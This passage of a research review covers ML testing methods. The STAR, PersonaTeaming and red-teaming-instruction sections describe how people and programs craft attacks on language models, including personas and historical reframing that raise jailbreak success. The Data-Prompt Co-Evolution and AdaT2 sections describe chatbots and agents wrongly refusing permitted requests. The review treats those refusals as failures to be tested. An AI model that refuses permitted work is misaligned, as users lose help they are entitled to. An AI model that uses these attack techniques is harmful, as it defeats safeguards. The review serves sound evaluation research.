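Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the two embeddings, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The next search favors images like the failures when $\lambda$ is near 0, and images of the topic in general when it is near 1. AdaVision then retrieves the existing photographs nearest to $q$. It therefore avoids the strange results of Amplio's interpolation, but it can't fill a region where its collection has no photographs.

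AdaVision also has a loop for finding topics. It prompts GPT-3 with questions, such as what unusual varieties of stop sign exist, then combines the answers with earlier topics that had high failure rates to prompt GPT-3 for more topics.

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Participants tested ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, on bananas and brooms; Google's object detector on bicycles and stop signs; and OFA-Huge, a captioning model, on kitchens and schools. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full program and the same time with a version that searched only by topic name. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full program. Twelve of the 40 found at least two failure-prone topics with it, while one did with the simpler version. Google's detector, for example, missed stop signs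 partly covered in snow.

The simpler version also lacked topic suggestions and automatic labels, so the study can't show which feature made the difference. A separate test isolated the search, using 12 fixed topics and retrieving 100 images for each. Once there were a few failures to start from, searching near them found more failures than searching by topic name.

The researchers also compared AdaVision with Domino, which groups a classifier's errors on an existing test set and writes a caption for each group. For six kinds of object, they took five topics from each method and measured how often the classifier failed on 50 new photographs per topic.

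| Source of the topics | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 (%) | Failure rate, ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the object | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Domino, captions written with BERT | 8.6 | 20.4 |
| Domino, captions written with OFA | 7.3 | 25.5 |
| AdaVision | 28.5 | 56.9 |

AdaVision's users had tested only ViT-H/14, but their topics were also hard for the older ResNet-50. The comparison also favours Domino by leaving out its nonsensical captions, such as "a photo of setup by banana". However, the new photographs came from LAION-5B, which AdaVision's users had searched, while Domino had only the images in a standard test set. Part of AdaVision's advantage may therefore come from the much larger collection rather than from having a person in the loop.

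### Fine-tuning on AdaVision's topics

Gao and colleagues next fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of AdaVision's 30 topics. As a control, which the car-detector study lacked, they trained another copy of the classifier on 600 ordinary photographs of the same six objects.

| Accuracy (%) on | Before | After ordinary images | After AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New LAION-5B images from the 30 topics | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
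| Google images from the 30 topics | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| 19 control topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, the standard test set | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| The same objects in five other datasets | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

Accuracy on new images from the difficult topics rose by 18.6 percentage points, but ordinary images alone raised it by 9.9, so targeting failures accounts for a little under half of the improvement. On Google images, it accounts for 7.7 of the 13.9 points. Unlike the car detector's test images, the new images were not selected for being failures, so selection doesn't inflate the improvement.

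The control topics contain similar scenes with a different correct answer. ViT-H/14 tended to predict "microwave" when an image showed a kitchen counter, so one control topic consists of kitchens with a microwave. Accuracy on these topics stayed about the same, which suggests that the classifier didn't simply learn to stop predicting "microwave".

The experiment covered one round of training on six kinds of object. Repeating it for captioning or object detection would take more work, because a "failed" label doesn't include the correct caption or the object's position.

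### Searching near failures or in gaps

Amplio and GapMiner can search for areas with few examples without running the model under test. AdaTest and AdaVision instead search near known failures. This usually finds more failures quickly, because a classifier that misclassifies one negated sentence will probably misclassify others. But the search can stay near the first weakness it finds.

Suppose the moderation filter from the earlier example misses most drug offers in emoji and most slang that encourages self-harm. A tester who starts with slang and follows the failures might find 40 in 50 attempts without ever trying an emoji. Another who spreads 50 attempts over the sparse cells of the table might find only 15, but they would reveal both weaknesses. (These numbers are invented.)

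There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg had debugged six topics with AdaTest until further failures became hard to find. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, started from the same data with a different search method and quickly found about five more kinds of failure in each topic. AdaTest's search had probably run out of failures near the ones it was following, and its users took that as a sign that few remained.

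None of these experiments compares both kinds of search on the same target for the same amount of time. The car-detector study comes closest. Concentrating on settings that were common among earlier errors found only about 15 per cent more errors than spreading the attempts evenly, so a tester might prefer the wider coverage.

Some methods combine the two approaches. DeepHyperion looks for a failure in every cell of its map. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) describes an earlier method by Gagan Bansal and Daniel Weld that scores a set of errors higher the more of the data it covers. In AdaTest, the user has to provide this breadth by moving to a new topic when the current one becomes repetitive.

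### Turning one error into a hypothesis

A tester can also look beyond the first error by explaining it and considering where else the explanation might apply. Lippmann and colleagues tried this with unknown unknowns, which they define as wrong answers a classifier gives with at least 0.65 confidence.

In one example, changing "haphazard" to "thoughtless" in a negative film review caused such an error. A person or GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, then wrote two hypotheses. The first, called abstraction, explains the error in a way that covers similar ones. For this review, GPT-3.5 proposed that replacing certain adjectives changes how the director's skill comes across. The second, called extrapolation, gives a different possible cause of error in the same kind of text. GPT-3.5 suggested the word "hypocrite", which might describe a character without condemning the film. The same person or model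 then wrote new reviews to fit each hypothesis and labelled them.

The researchers added these examples to the training set, enlarging it by about 2 per cent, and retrained two classifiers, BERT and Llama 2. For comparison, they instead added the same number of known errors with corrected labels. They counted unknown unknowns on test texts that a program had altered by swapping words or characters. The table gives the total counts across both classifiers and both kinds of alteration.

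| Task | Original | Corrected errors added | GPT-3.5 examples added | Human examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 2,482 | 2,354 | 2,046 | 1,504 |
| Is a film review positive? | 5,266 | 4,876 | 3,982 | 4,290 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 6,351 | 5,488 | 4,913 | 6,134 |

Examples from GPT-3.5 reduced errors by 22 per cent on average, and those from people by 16 per cent. People did better than GPT-3.5 in all four comparisons on sentence pairs but in none on the question task, which several of them misunderstood. In one of those comparisons, their examples increased errors by 5 per cent. The 168 participants cost \$1,072 and GPT-3.5 cost \$46.

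A lower count of unknown unknowns doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. If the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer drops from 0.70 to 0.60, the error is no longer an unknown unknown, but the answer is still wrong. Lippmann and colleagues found that retraining lowered confidence in wrong answers, and accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within one percentage point. Lower confidence is much more useful if a person reviews uncertain cases.

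The experiment also has no untargeted control, in which the same number of new film reviews would be written without a hypothesis. This comparison would show how much the hypotheses contributed, and AdaVision's results suggest that untargeted reviews could produce a large share of the improvement. The results also combine abstraction with extrapolation, so they don't show whether extrapolation led to weaknesses far from the original errors.

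### When one fix causes another failure

Training a model to correct one behaviour can damage another. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a sentiment classifier to stop rating neutral sentences about immigration as negative. The classifier then rated "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral, apparently because it had learned that anything about immigration is neutral. The Debugging Loop is meant to catch such shortcuts by testing the model again after every round of training.

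To measure the effect, they used the loop to fix six topics in a sentiment classifier and six in a classifier that detects duplicate questions. Each topic took three or four rounds and around 50 tests. Training on these tests usually fixed the chosen topics and some others without breaking any, while training on data from CheckList templates often broke other topics. Training on data from only the first round also tended to break topics, so both repeated testing and varied sentences seem to matter.

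AdaTest data raised the duplicate detector's accuracy from 44.4 to 53.8 per cent on PAWS, a set of question pairs made difficult by rearranging words. Template data lowered it from the same starting point to 32.9 per cent. On ordinary questions, accuracy fell from 91.9 to 91.1 per cent with AdaTest data.

The Debugging Loop still depends on the user testing in the right places. Khani and Ribeiro designed CoDev to find those places automatically. In CoDev, a concept is a kind of input with a rule for the correct output. Each concept has a small local model, while a global model learns from all the concepts and the original data. GPT-3 generates inputs on which a concept's local model and the global model disagree, and the user labels them. CoDev uses each label to correct whichever model is wrong. When the user adds a concept, CoDev also compares the new global model with the local models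 of all earlier concepts.

Khani and Ribeiro explain the idea with a model that multiplies three input values by three weights and adds the results. In training, it chooses the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose a concept has one example, the input (1, 1, 0) with the correct output 2. The local model's weights are then (1, 1, 0). The original data also has one example, (0, 1, 1), with the output 2. To fit both examples, the global model uses the weights

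$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3},\ \tfrac{4}{3},\ \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Both models predict the concept's example correctly, but for the input (0, 0, 1), the local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts 2/3. If the user says that 0 is correct, the global model's weights become (0, 2, 0), which fit all three examples. Adding more inputs such as (2, 2, 0) would never have revealed the error.

To compare CoDev with AdaTest, they took pairs of concepts that might interfere and trained the duplicate detector on the first concept alone, then on both. They labelled 50 inputs from the first concept on which the two versions disagreed.

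| Effect of adding the second concept | CoDev | AdaTest |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting concepts: answers broken / fixed | 7 / 5 | 24 / 2 |
| Similar concepts: answers broken / fixed | 9 / 20 | 18 / 18 |

CoDev broke fewer answers in both cases. However, it added to AdaTest's data, so its models also had more labels to learn from. The figures don't show how many answers changed overall, because the researchers looked only at inputs on which the two versions disagreed.

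Another experiment compared ways of choosing examples from an existing pool, with the same number of labels for each. On two concepts in logical inference, average accuracy was 91.9 per cent with CoDev's selection by disagreement, 91.6 per cent with selection by the model's uncertainty, and 89.6 per cent with random selection. On four categories of product reviews, the figures were 88.2, 87.9 and 87.6 per cent respectively. Disagreement is therefore a good guide, but in these tests it was hardly better than the model's uncertainty.

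Disagreement between the local and global models can also lead the generator into a region with no examples. Khani and Ribeiro started CoDev with ten product reviews in which every mention of battery life was positive and every mention of skin was negative. GPT-3 soon began to write the missing combinations, because the two models disagreed about them. After another model, standing in for a user, supplied 50 more labels, accuracy on all such reviews rose from 82.6 to 94.5 per cent. Adding more reviews from the biased sample instead lowered it to 80.7 per cent, though that method could not have found the missing combinations.

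In a pilot with four users, the disagreements gradually moved to sentences that the users themselves couldn't decide how to label. Two users may also want different labels for the same sentence. CoDev can reveal such a conflict, but more training data can't resolve it.

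## Safety tests organised by persona, risk category and written rule

CoDev's users add concepts one at a time, as they notice problems. Safety teams more often begin with a list, such as the risks named in a content policy, and check that each entry has enough tests. Testers in the Amplio study wanted to use their own taxonomy for this work. As with the moderation table, a list doesn't show gaps outside its own categories, so a team that sorts its prompts only by type of harm may not notice that it has no tests for a certain kind of user or company rule.

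### Instructions assembled from risk categories

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, was an early attempt to control what human red teamers test. A program fills in an instruction template with random values for up to five parameters: the rule that the tester should get the model to break, the intensity of the attack, the kind of use to imitate, a topic that the tester chooses and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group. Following these instructions, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary language model.

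Crossing race with gender revealed a weakness that testing either category alone would have missed. In an exploratory analysis, the model produced stereotypes about women of colour more readily than about white men, although it was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender. Finer categories require more data, because each one needs enough conversations for a reliable failure rate. Testers can also keep only so many requirements in mind, so Weidinger and colleagues stopped at two-way combinations of race and gender.

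They then compared STAR with two exercises that had more open-ended instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged for bad model behaviour. They embedded up to 4,000 conversations from each source, projected them with UMAP and divided the result into 20 clusters, six of which appear here.

| Cluster | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
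|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 1,013 | 140 | 45 | 65 |
| Racism | 645 | 75 | 80 | 54 |
| Medicine and wellness | 564 | 139 | 147 | 124 |
| Help with malicious acts | 39 | 797 | 35 | 13 |
| Advice and recommendations | 52 | 20 | 16 | 954 |
| Image analysis and software | 0 | 1 | 11 | 426 |

The cluster counts don't show the improved coverage claimed in STAR's abstract. The entropy measure that gave about seven equally full cells for the moderation table gives about 10 equally full clusters for STAR, 11 for Anthropic's exercise and 13 for DEF CON's. The counts do show that STAR's instructions controlled which clusters people's conversations fell into. The first three clusters in the table hold 56 per cent of STAR's conversations, compared with 9 per cent of Anthropic's and 7 per cent of DEF CON's.

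All three exercises barely covered what users complained about most. The last two clusters hold 44 per cent of the flagged conversations but less than 1 per cent of those from the exercises. This is partly because STAR's testers couldn't upload files, and users may have flagged advice that was useless but harmless. A policy about harmful content may also have no category for poor advice, in which case testers following instructions based on it would never look for it.

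STAR also tested whether belonging to a group makes someone better at testing on its behalf. People who attacked the model about their own group succeeded no more often than outsiders. They did judge the responses differently: annotators from the targeted group saw hate speech in 50 per cent of the relevant conversations, and outsiders in 41 per cent. For stereotypes, the difference was small and not significant. (The combined figure for outsiders is unreliable, because the paper gives it as 30 per cent in the text and 39 per cent in a table.)

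### Rewriting prompts from a persona's point of view

A persona is a description of an imagined person, which product designers use to think about their customers. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses personas to alter prompts. It builds on RainbowPlus, an automatic program in which a language model rewrites seed prompts to fit a risk category and an attack style, such as misspelling. PersonaTeaming adds a persona to the model's rewriting instructions. A seed that asks for a discriminatory argument might then become a political adviser's request for help with a campaign. The persona supplies the adviser's motive and situation, which the category and style don't specify.

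The researchers wrote four personas by hand. Two are red-teaming experts (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), described mainly by their skills and motives. The other two are ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor), described mainly by their background and daily life. GPT-4o can also invent a persona to suit the current prompt. It then scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the prompt, and the program keeps the one with the higher score, or the new one if they tie.

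For the automatic comparison, Deng and colleagues took up to 150 seed prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and attacked six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. The table shows averages over the six models. Diversity ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Successful attacks (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
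| None | 15.3 | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | About 21 | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7 | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3 | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3 | 0.632 |
| Invented ordinary users | 16.0 | 0.670 |

Invented experts improved on RainbowPlus in both columns. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes attacks more successful, while details of a person's life make them more diverse. This is plausible, but there are only four handwritten personas, and the success of the best one, the historical revisionist, may have little to do with motive. This persona moves requests into the past, which one of RainbowPlus's attack styles already did. Historical terms were also typical of the prompts that succeeded without any persona, so the revisionist may only have concentrated the search on a weakness that RainbowPlus had already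 found.

The diversity score is also weak evidence of wider coverage. A yoga instructor's vocabulary raises the score even if the underlying request stays the same, and the score can't show whether personas exposed kinds of harm that RainbowPlus missed. No condition added the same amount of background about something other than a person, so the benefit of a persona is hard to separate from that of a more elaborate prompt. GPT-4o also wrote the attacks, judged whether they succeeded and served as one of the six targets.

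Gaps are also harder to find in a set of personas because it has no blank cells. Fifty invented people might include nobody over 70 and nobody who writes in a second language, but a tester will notice only after sorting them by age and language, which amounts to making a grid. Deng and colleagues advise teams to review regularly who is missing from their personas and whether any have become caricatures. They also recommend reporting the personas that failed to elicit harm, so that readers can see how much of the population the test covered.

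### Eleven practitioners try categories and personas

Deng and colleagues built an interface in which testers write their own personas, because invented ones only approximate real perspectives. They recruited 11 practitioners who evaluate and red-team generative AI at work. Each spent about 10 minutes rewriting three seed prompts by hand, then 10 minutes using lists of risk categories and attack styles, and finally about 30 minutes using personas. In that last session, testers could edit the resulting prompts and ask for suggestions for further changes.

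All 11 testers were surprised by the prompts generated from their own personas and said they would not have thought of those directions. They found these prompts more natural than those based on categories. The categories helped too, and one tester wished they had been available in the manual session. Several testers valued the suggestions mainly for helping them when they were stuck, and used them to think of ideas that weren't among the suggestions.

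Ten of the 11 testers wrote a persona based on themselves, usually with hobbies and personal background. When they described someone else, they tended to write about expertise, and two included specific manipulation tactics. Testers were more reluctant to pursue harmful content in the first person. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." This can leave gaps in a test set even when the list of categories is complete. Writing about a fictional person may reduce the discomfort, but the prompts may then be less like those of real users. One tester noticed that most of the generated prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. AdaTest's users had the same problem when they wrote political statements for the other side.

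The study can't show that personas work better than categories, because testers always used personas last, after 20 minutes of practice, and had three times as long to use them. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the ordering problem, treat most of their findings as qualitative, and don't compare success rates between sessions.

Their main statistical result is that testers who made more edits to the generated prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The researchers conclude that editing is the more productive strategy. However, every edit is another chance to succeed, and writing personas leaves less time for editing. The record of successes also seems to contain an error, since one tester has no successes in this analysis but carries out a successful attack elsewhere in the paper.

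### How the wording of instructions affects results

Red-teaming exercises need written instructions, whether people or programs carry them out. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them with human testers. The instructions ranged in length from one line to hundreds of words, and in scope from any bad behaviour to a single named risk. Only some defined harm or gave worked examples.

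To measure the effect of these differences, Feffer and colleagues took five real instructions written for human testers. They had a language model revise each one for three areas of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, ranging from naming only the area to naming one specific harm. A language model then followed each of the 45 versions to write 100 attack prompts, which a standard program refined and sent to five target models. Removing faulty responses left 20,812 attacks to analyse.

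| Property of the instructions | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| Broad / intermediate / narrow description of the harm | 18.3 / 16.1 / 17.3 |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0 / 14.9 / 19.2 |
| With / without worked examples | 21.7 / 14.4 |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1 / 18.7 |

All four effects were statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than 20,812 attacks suggest. The original instruction, one of five, fully determines whether an instruction has examples or definitions, so any other difference between the originals could explain the result. The analysis also treats attacks from the same instruction as more independent than they are. The ranking of short and long instructions reverses once the statistical model adjusts for other differences. The effect of detail also varied by type of harm. Narrower descriptions lowered the success rate for physical harm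 and harm to autonomy, but the narrowest description worked best for psychological harm.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that a lack of failures in some area may reflect the instructions as much as the model, and that red-teaming reports should disclose those instructions. However, their main measure is how often attacks succeed, which doesn't show how wide a range the attacks cover. The study also had no human participants, so any effect on people is an inference.

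STAR provides more direct evidence about people, because its testers' conversations clustered around the harms in their instructions. Human guidance can therefore narrow a search as well as widen it. If a company doubles its team but gives everyone the same instructions, many of the new prompts will probably resemble the old ones. Leaving the instructions open doesn't solve this, since Anthropic's testers concentrated on malicious use on their own. STAR's random parameters spread testers out, but only across the listed categories. To measure the effect of instructions, researchers could randomly assign testers to different ones and compare which areas each group covers.

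### Growing a test set while writing the rules

Developers often want a model to follow product-specific rules that no general list of risks includes. They may not know exactly what those rules are until they see difficult cases. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a system in which a developer writes the rules and collects tests for them at the same time.

Suppose a developer has instructed a banking chatbot to answer only questions about finance. The system uses this instruction to generate requests that the chatbot might handle badly, such as a question about credit scores from someone applying for jobs. If the chatbot refuses because the question mentions employment, the developer marks the response incorrect and gives a reason. The system writes three similar requests so that the developer can check whether the reason applies more widely, then proposes a change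 to the instruction. The labelled requests join the test set, and the chatbot answers the whole set again after each revision. A language model judges the new answers, but the developer can overrule it.

Lee and Kahng first simulated this process, using four fixed moderation policies in place of developers. About 64 per cent of the system's requests exposed a failure, compared with 50 per cent when the generator only tried to make the model fail and 3 per cent when it wrote typical requests. Seven rounds of revision raised the model's accuracy on 20 real comments from 41 to 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy then stopped improving.

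In the user study, 16 university students each wrote a moderation policy for a campus forum and another for a restaurant review site, with up to 10 minutes for each. They wrote one policy with the full system and the other in a plain editor, where they had to invent their own test cases.

| Result | Full system | Plain editor |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the test set | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Average number of categories covered, out of 24 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
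| Share of tests that exposed a failure | 52% | 27% |
| Match between the model and the student's own labels (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The full system increased the size of the test set by 79 per cent but the number of categories covered by only 18 per cent. Asking for three similar requests at a time naturally has this effect, and one student complained that the generated examples seemed alike. The researchers also devised the 24 categories themselves, using properties such as severity and target, so a comment outside them would not count as wider coverage.

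The higher F1 score is evidence that the model behaved better, not only that more failures were found. The students labelled 20 real comments after each task, and the model's labels matched theirs more often when it followed instructions written with the full system. Only the instructions changed, without any training. However, seeing the generated cases may have changed the students' opinions as well as their instructions. The plain editor also lacked several features of the full system, so the study doesn't show how much the test cases contributed compared with the suggested revisions.

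### Testing both sides of a rule

A rule divides requests into those that satisfy its condition and those that don't. For example, an airline might require all flights in a reservation to be in the same cabin class. Its booking agent should agree to move both flights to economy but refuse to move only one. An agent that refuses every change will pass a test in which the user requests the forbidden change, and the mistake will appear only when the user requests the permitted one.

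*AdaT2* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates such tests without seeing the agent's policy. A language model plays the customer in 24 exploratory conversations. The program then extracts statements from the agent's replies, each giving a condition and what the agent should do when it holds. Another language model turns a statement into a plain test. It can also combine the statement with one of 91 instructions for altering a test, such as leaving out a required input. The alteration may change whether the request meets the rule's condition, or bring the request under a different rule.

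In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions gave 11,466 possible pairs, but the program could try at most 400. It picks the statement $h$ that differs most from those already used:

$$v(h) = 1 - \max_{h' \in H^+} \cos(e_h, e_{h'})$$

Here $H^+$ is the set of statements that already have an altered test, and $e_h$ is the embedding of $h$. A high value of $v(h)$ means no similar statement has such a test yet, so the program searches for gaps among rules much as other methods search for gaps among prompts.

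The program learns which instructions have worked before and prefers those that often produce a usable test and whose tests the agent tends to pass. AdaTest does the opposite and follows failures. Lin and colleagues chose to favour passed tests because a failed test may itself be wrong, but this means the program may use an instruction less when it exposes real faults.

The tested agents covered four areas of customer service. The table counts a test as valid if it checks a rule, its facts are true, its messages lead to the intended situation, and the expected behaviour follows from the agent's materials or general knowledge. The stricter percentage counts a test only if all the expected behaviour follows from the agent's prompt, tools or knowledge base. The last two columns count only rules defined in those materials.

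| Area | Tests | Valid (%) | Strictly valid (%) | Rules covered | Covered on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 300 | 88.3 | 83.3 | 75 | 13 |
| Banking | 300 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 147 | 11 |
| Retail | 276 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 71 | 15 |
| Telecom | 300 | 74.3 | 62.7 | 77 | 7 |

AgentEval, an earlier method that started from the same conversations, had a lower share of strictly valid tests in every area (48 to 68 per cent). But it covered 71 airline rules with 90 tests and 70 retail rules with 83 tests, so AdaT2's much larger test sets added little coverage in those two areas. AdaT2's advantage was clearer in banking, where it covered 147 rules to AgentEval's 82.

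Despite its purpose, AdaT2 covered both sides of at most about a fifth of the rules in any area. Lin and colleagues also did not count all the rules in each policy, so the share that tests covered is unknown. A separate experiment gives some idea of what was missing. The researchers altered one rule at a time in the airline and retail agents, making eight changes to each. AdaT2's tests detected all eight changes in the airline agent but only four in the retail agent. They missed changes to the accepted reasons for cancelling an order, for example. On the unaltered agents, the tests revealed 12 failures that a researcher confirmed as real.

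Because the program relies on the agent's own replies, it may never test a rule that the agent doesn't mention during the exploratory conversations. If the agent consistently gets a rule wrong, the program may treat the mistake as the expected behaviour, and the agent will pass. Lin and colleagues assume that agents usually follow their policies, which would make such mistakes less likely.

No person chooses or writes AdaT2's individual tests. Another language model, which can read the policy, judges which tests are valid. One of the researchers checked 60 of its judgements and agreed with 85 per cent. Two other models agreed with the researcher on only 65 and 67 per cent, so the percentages in the table depend on which model judges validity. The researcher also reviewed every failure of a valid test on the unaltered agents, but knew which method had produced each one. Nobody ranks the rules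 by importance, so a rule about cabin classes counts as much towards coverage as one that protects a customer's bank account.

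## Augmentations chosen from domain knowledge for wildlife, tumour and bird data

AdaVision and the car-detector experiment first found a model's failures and then trained it on similar cases. Someone who knows how conditions will differ in use can prepare a model before it fails. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, tested this on models that learn from a few cameras, hospitals or microphones and then have to work at new ones. (Irena Gao also led the AdaVision study.)

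A wildlife camera stays in one place, so all its photographs have nearly the same background. If one camera mostly photographs elephants, a classifier may learn to recognise the trees behind them, which won't help it identify elephants at other cameras. But some differences between cameras are useful, so a classifier shouldn't ignore them all. A dry savanna makes an elephant more likely, and a Guatemalan forest practically rules one out. Some animals are so blurred or well hidden that even a person would struggle to identify them without such clues.

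### Sorting features by how they vary

Gao and colleagues divide an input's features into four groups, according to whether each feature varies by site and whether it helps predict the correct answer at sites in general.

| | Helps at sites in general | Doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Varies by site | Habitat ($x_{\text{robust}}$) | Background details, such as the number of trees ($x_{\text{spu}}$, for "spurious") |
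| Doesn't vary by site | The animal ($x_{\text{obj}}$) | Which way the animal faces ($x_{\text{noise}}$) |

Generic augmentations, such as flipping an image, change only $x_{\text{noise}}$. Domain-invariant methods try to remove everything in the top row. A targeted augmentation replaces only the spurious features:

$$A(x) = f(x_{\text{obj}},\ x_{\text{noise}},\ x_{\text{robust}},\ x'_{\text{spu}})$$

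Here $f$ is whatever process combines the features into a photograph, and $x'_{\text{spu}}$ is a random replacement. A person has to decide which features are spurious and find a way to change them without altering the others.

For wildlife, the researchers used iWildCam, whose training photographs come from 243 cameras. Their program cuts out an animal and pastes it onto an empty photograph from a camera that has recorded the same species. This adds examples where a camera has few photographs of a species, but not where it has none, because a camera that has never recorded an elephant is probably in the wrong habitat. The method helps least when only one camera has recorded a species, since all the new backgrounds then come from that camera.

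The tumour dataset, Camelyon17, consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes. Hospitals stain tissue in slightly different colours, and with only three hospitals in the training data, colour happens to correlate with cancer. The augmentation converts each pixel into amounts of stain, multiplies these by a random factor within 5 or 10 per cent of 1, adds a small random amount, and converts the result back into a colour. It does not change the shapes of the cells because they are evidence of a tumour, even though they also vary by hospital, as some hospitals see more advanced cancers.

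The bird dataset contains 4,897 five-second recordings of 31 species from 12 microphones in Hawaii, the Amazon and the north-eastern United States. The classifier takes each recording as a spectrogram, a picture of pitch over time. The program pastes a bird's call onto a bird-free recording from the same region, so the background keeps the sounds of local insects. It then varies the spectrogram's colours to imitate different microphone settings.

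### Results at new sites

The table gives scores at sites that were not in the training data. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Training | Wildlife (macro F1, %) | Tumours (accuracy, %) | Birds (macro F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
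| Mixing inputs with the same answer from different sites | 29.6 | 73.6 | 29.4 |
| Best other domain-invariant method | 30.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation did best on all three tasks. The gain for tumours is especially large, because half the patches contain a tumour, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Accuracy also rose on new patches from the training hospitals, from 89.3 to 96.7 per cent.

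However, the tests covered few sites, with one hospital for the tumour data and three microphones for the bird data. Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, covers five hospitals, but three supplied the training data and one was used to choose settings. The researchers averaged over 20 training runs, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run, but not that it would hold at other hospitals.

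The targeted methods also had more information. They need masks from other neural networks to cut out animals, and boxes drawn by experts for bird calls. Most of the competing methods use neither, so part of the gain may come from knowing where the animal is.

A further experiment tested the effect of preserving habitat. When the program pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, the wildlife score fell from 36.5 to 34.7. When it pasted bird calls onto recordings from any region, the bird score fell from 37.8 to 33.7. Both scores are still better than with no augmentation, so most of the improvement came from varying the background and the rest from matching the habitat. Varying the colours of the spectrogram without pasting gave a bird score of 26.1, slightly worse than no augmentation.

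The gain is smaller when the starting model is stronger. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, the network that AdaVision uses for searching. Without augmentation, it scored 96.0 per cent on tumours at the new hospital. Varying the stain raised this to 97.1 per cent, a gain of 1.1 points compared with 25 for the weaker model, but still removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. On wildlife, the score rose from 43.5 to 45.5.

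### The effect of the number of sites

To explain these results, Gao and colleagues analyse a simple model in which each site has hidden attributes $\mu_{\text{robust}}$ and $\mu_{\text{spu}}$, drawn independently from normal distributions with variance $\tau^2$. An example from the site shows these attributes with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The correct answer is

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{robust}}^\top \mu_{\text{robust}} + \varepsilon$$

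where the $\beta$ terms are fixed weights and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The spurious attributes do not appear in this formula. But if there are only a few training sites, each with its own combination of attributes, a linear model can use the spurious ones to recognise the site and infer its habitat. More photographs from the same cameras don't prevent this, because they contain no new combinations. Only more sites do.

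Let $D$ be the number of training sites, $p_r$ the number of useful attributes that vary by site, and $p$ the number of all attributes that vary by site. The excess error $E$ is the expected squared error at new sites beyond that of the best possible linear model. With $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ and unlimited examples per site, training without augmentation gives

$$E \ge C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right) \quad \text{for } D < p, \qquad C = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\,\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

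Generic augmentation has the same lower limit, because with unlimited examples it changes nothing. Removing all site differences gives an excess error of exactly $C$, however many sites there are. With targeted augmentation and $\gamma^2 > 1$, the limit is an upper one:

$$E \le C\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{2(p_r+2)\log(4Dp_r)}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

This holds for any $r$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies $D > 2(p_r+2)\log(4Dp_r)/(1-r)^2$. The total number of attributes, $p$, no longer appears. The model no longer has to learn from $D$ sites that hundreds of attributes are irrelevant, because the augmentation already provides that information.

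The researchers' simulations use $\tau^2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, 5 useful attributes and 500 spurious ones. If the squares of the useful weights sum to 1, then $C = 10/11$, or about 0.91, and the formulas give these excess errors.

| Training | 200 sites | 400 sites |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation or generic augmentation | At least 0.55 | At least 0.19 |
| All site differences removed | 0.91 | 0.91 |
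| Targeted augmentation | At most 0.053 | At most 0.012 |

With 200 sites, targeted augmentation reduces the excess error by at least a factor of ten. But the condition on $r$ requires at least about 108 sites in this example, so the guarantee doesn't cover datasets with only three hospitals or nine training microphones. The evidence for those comes from the experiments and the simulations, in which the advantage also appeared outside the range of the proof.

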